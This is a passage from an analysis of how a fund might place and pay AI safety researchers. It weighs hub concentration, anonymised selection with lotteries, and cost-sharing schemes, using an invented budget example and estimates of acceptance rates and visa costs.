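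A group in one place also depends on one landlord, one main donor and one country's visa rules, so sending everyone to the same hub would be unwise, even if the hub were good.

The last decision is whether to reserve some money for people without well-known referees. The historical numbers on this question are the best available. The study by Becker and colleagues is good evidence that connections mattered, but it did not test whether a reserve would have worked.

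A fund could set aside a fifth of its places and fill them using work samples with the names removed. For people whose past work is confidential, the sample could be a short paid task. If too many people passed, the fund could draw lots among them. Drawing lots would be fair to applicants of similar merit and would let the fund properly compare people who got a grant with people who didn't.

### An invented example

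Suppose a fund has $10 million, and each researcher costs $200,000 a year in salary and other expenses. These figures are invented. The number of people it can help depends on how much the hosts pay:

| Terms | Cost to the fund per person | People | Years of work supported | Hosts pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost for two years | $400,000 | 25 | 50 | Nothing |
| Half the cost for two years | $200,000 | 50 | 100 | $10 million |
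| 75, 50 and 25 percent over three years | $300,000 | 33 | 99 | $9.9 million |

Half funding and the taper support almost the same number of years of work. The taper supports fewer people for longer, and the host's annual cost rises less at the end, from $150,000 to $200,000 instead of from $100,000 to $200,000.

Paying half of each salary supports twice as many researchers as paying full salaries on the same budget, but it may not keep more of them in safety work. If five of 25 fully funded researchers would have stayed in the field anyway, and 30 of 50 half-funded researchers would have too, both sets of grants keep 20 people in the field. This is quite possible, because a host that can pay half a salary is more likely than other hosts to have been able to pay all of it.

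Some offers will also fail. At the 58 percent arrival rate of the Rockefeller Foundation's wartime program, a fund would need to make about 43 offers to fill 25 places.

Making all 43 offers at once would be risky. If each person had an independent 58 percent chance of arriving, more than 25 would arrive a little under half the time, and each extra person would cost another $400,000. The fund could instead make offers in rounds. The first 25 offers would bring about 15 people, and the next ten about six more. Rounds are slower, so in an emergency it might be better to make more offers at the start and have another donor ready to pay for any people beyond 25.

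The 58 percent figure dates from wartime, when borders were closing. Today more people would probably reach their destination, but some would decline the fund's offer for a better-paid job. If 80 percent accepted and arrived, about 31 offers would be enough.

The $200,000 a year per person may be too low. A salary of $162,500, the middle of the range MATS advertised for its analyst, plus computing at the autumn fellowship's rate of $96,000 a year, comes to $258,500. At that price, $10 million would support 19 people for two years instead of 25. If the fund also had to pay the proposed $103,265 visa fee for each person, it could support only 16. Placing people with hosts exempt from the H-1B limit would bring the number back to 19.
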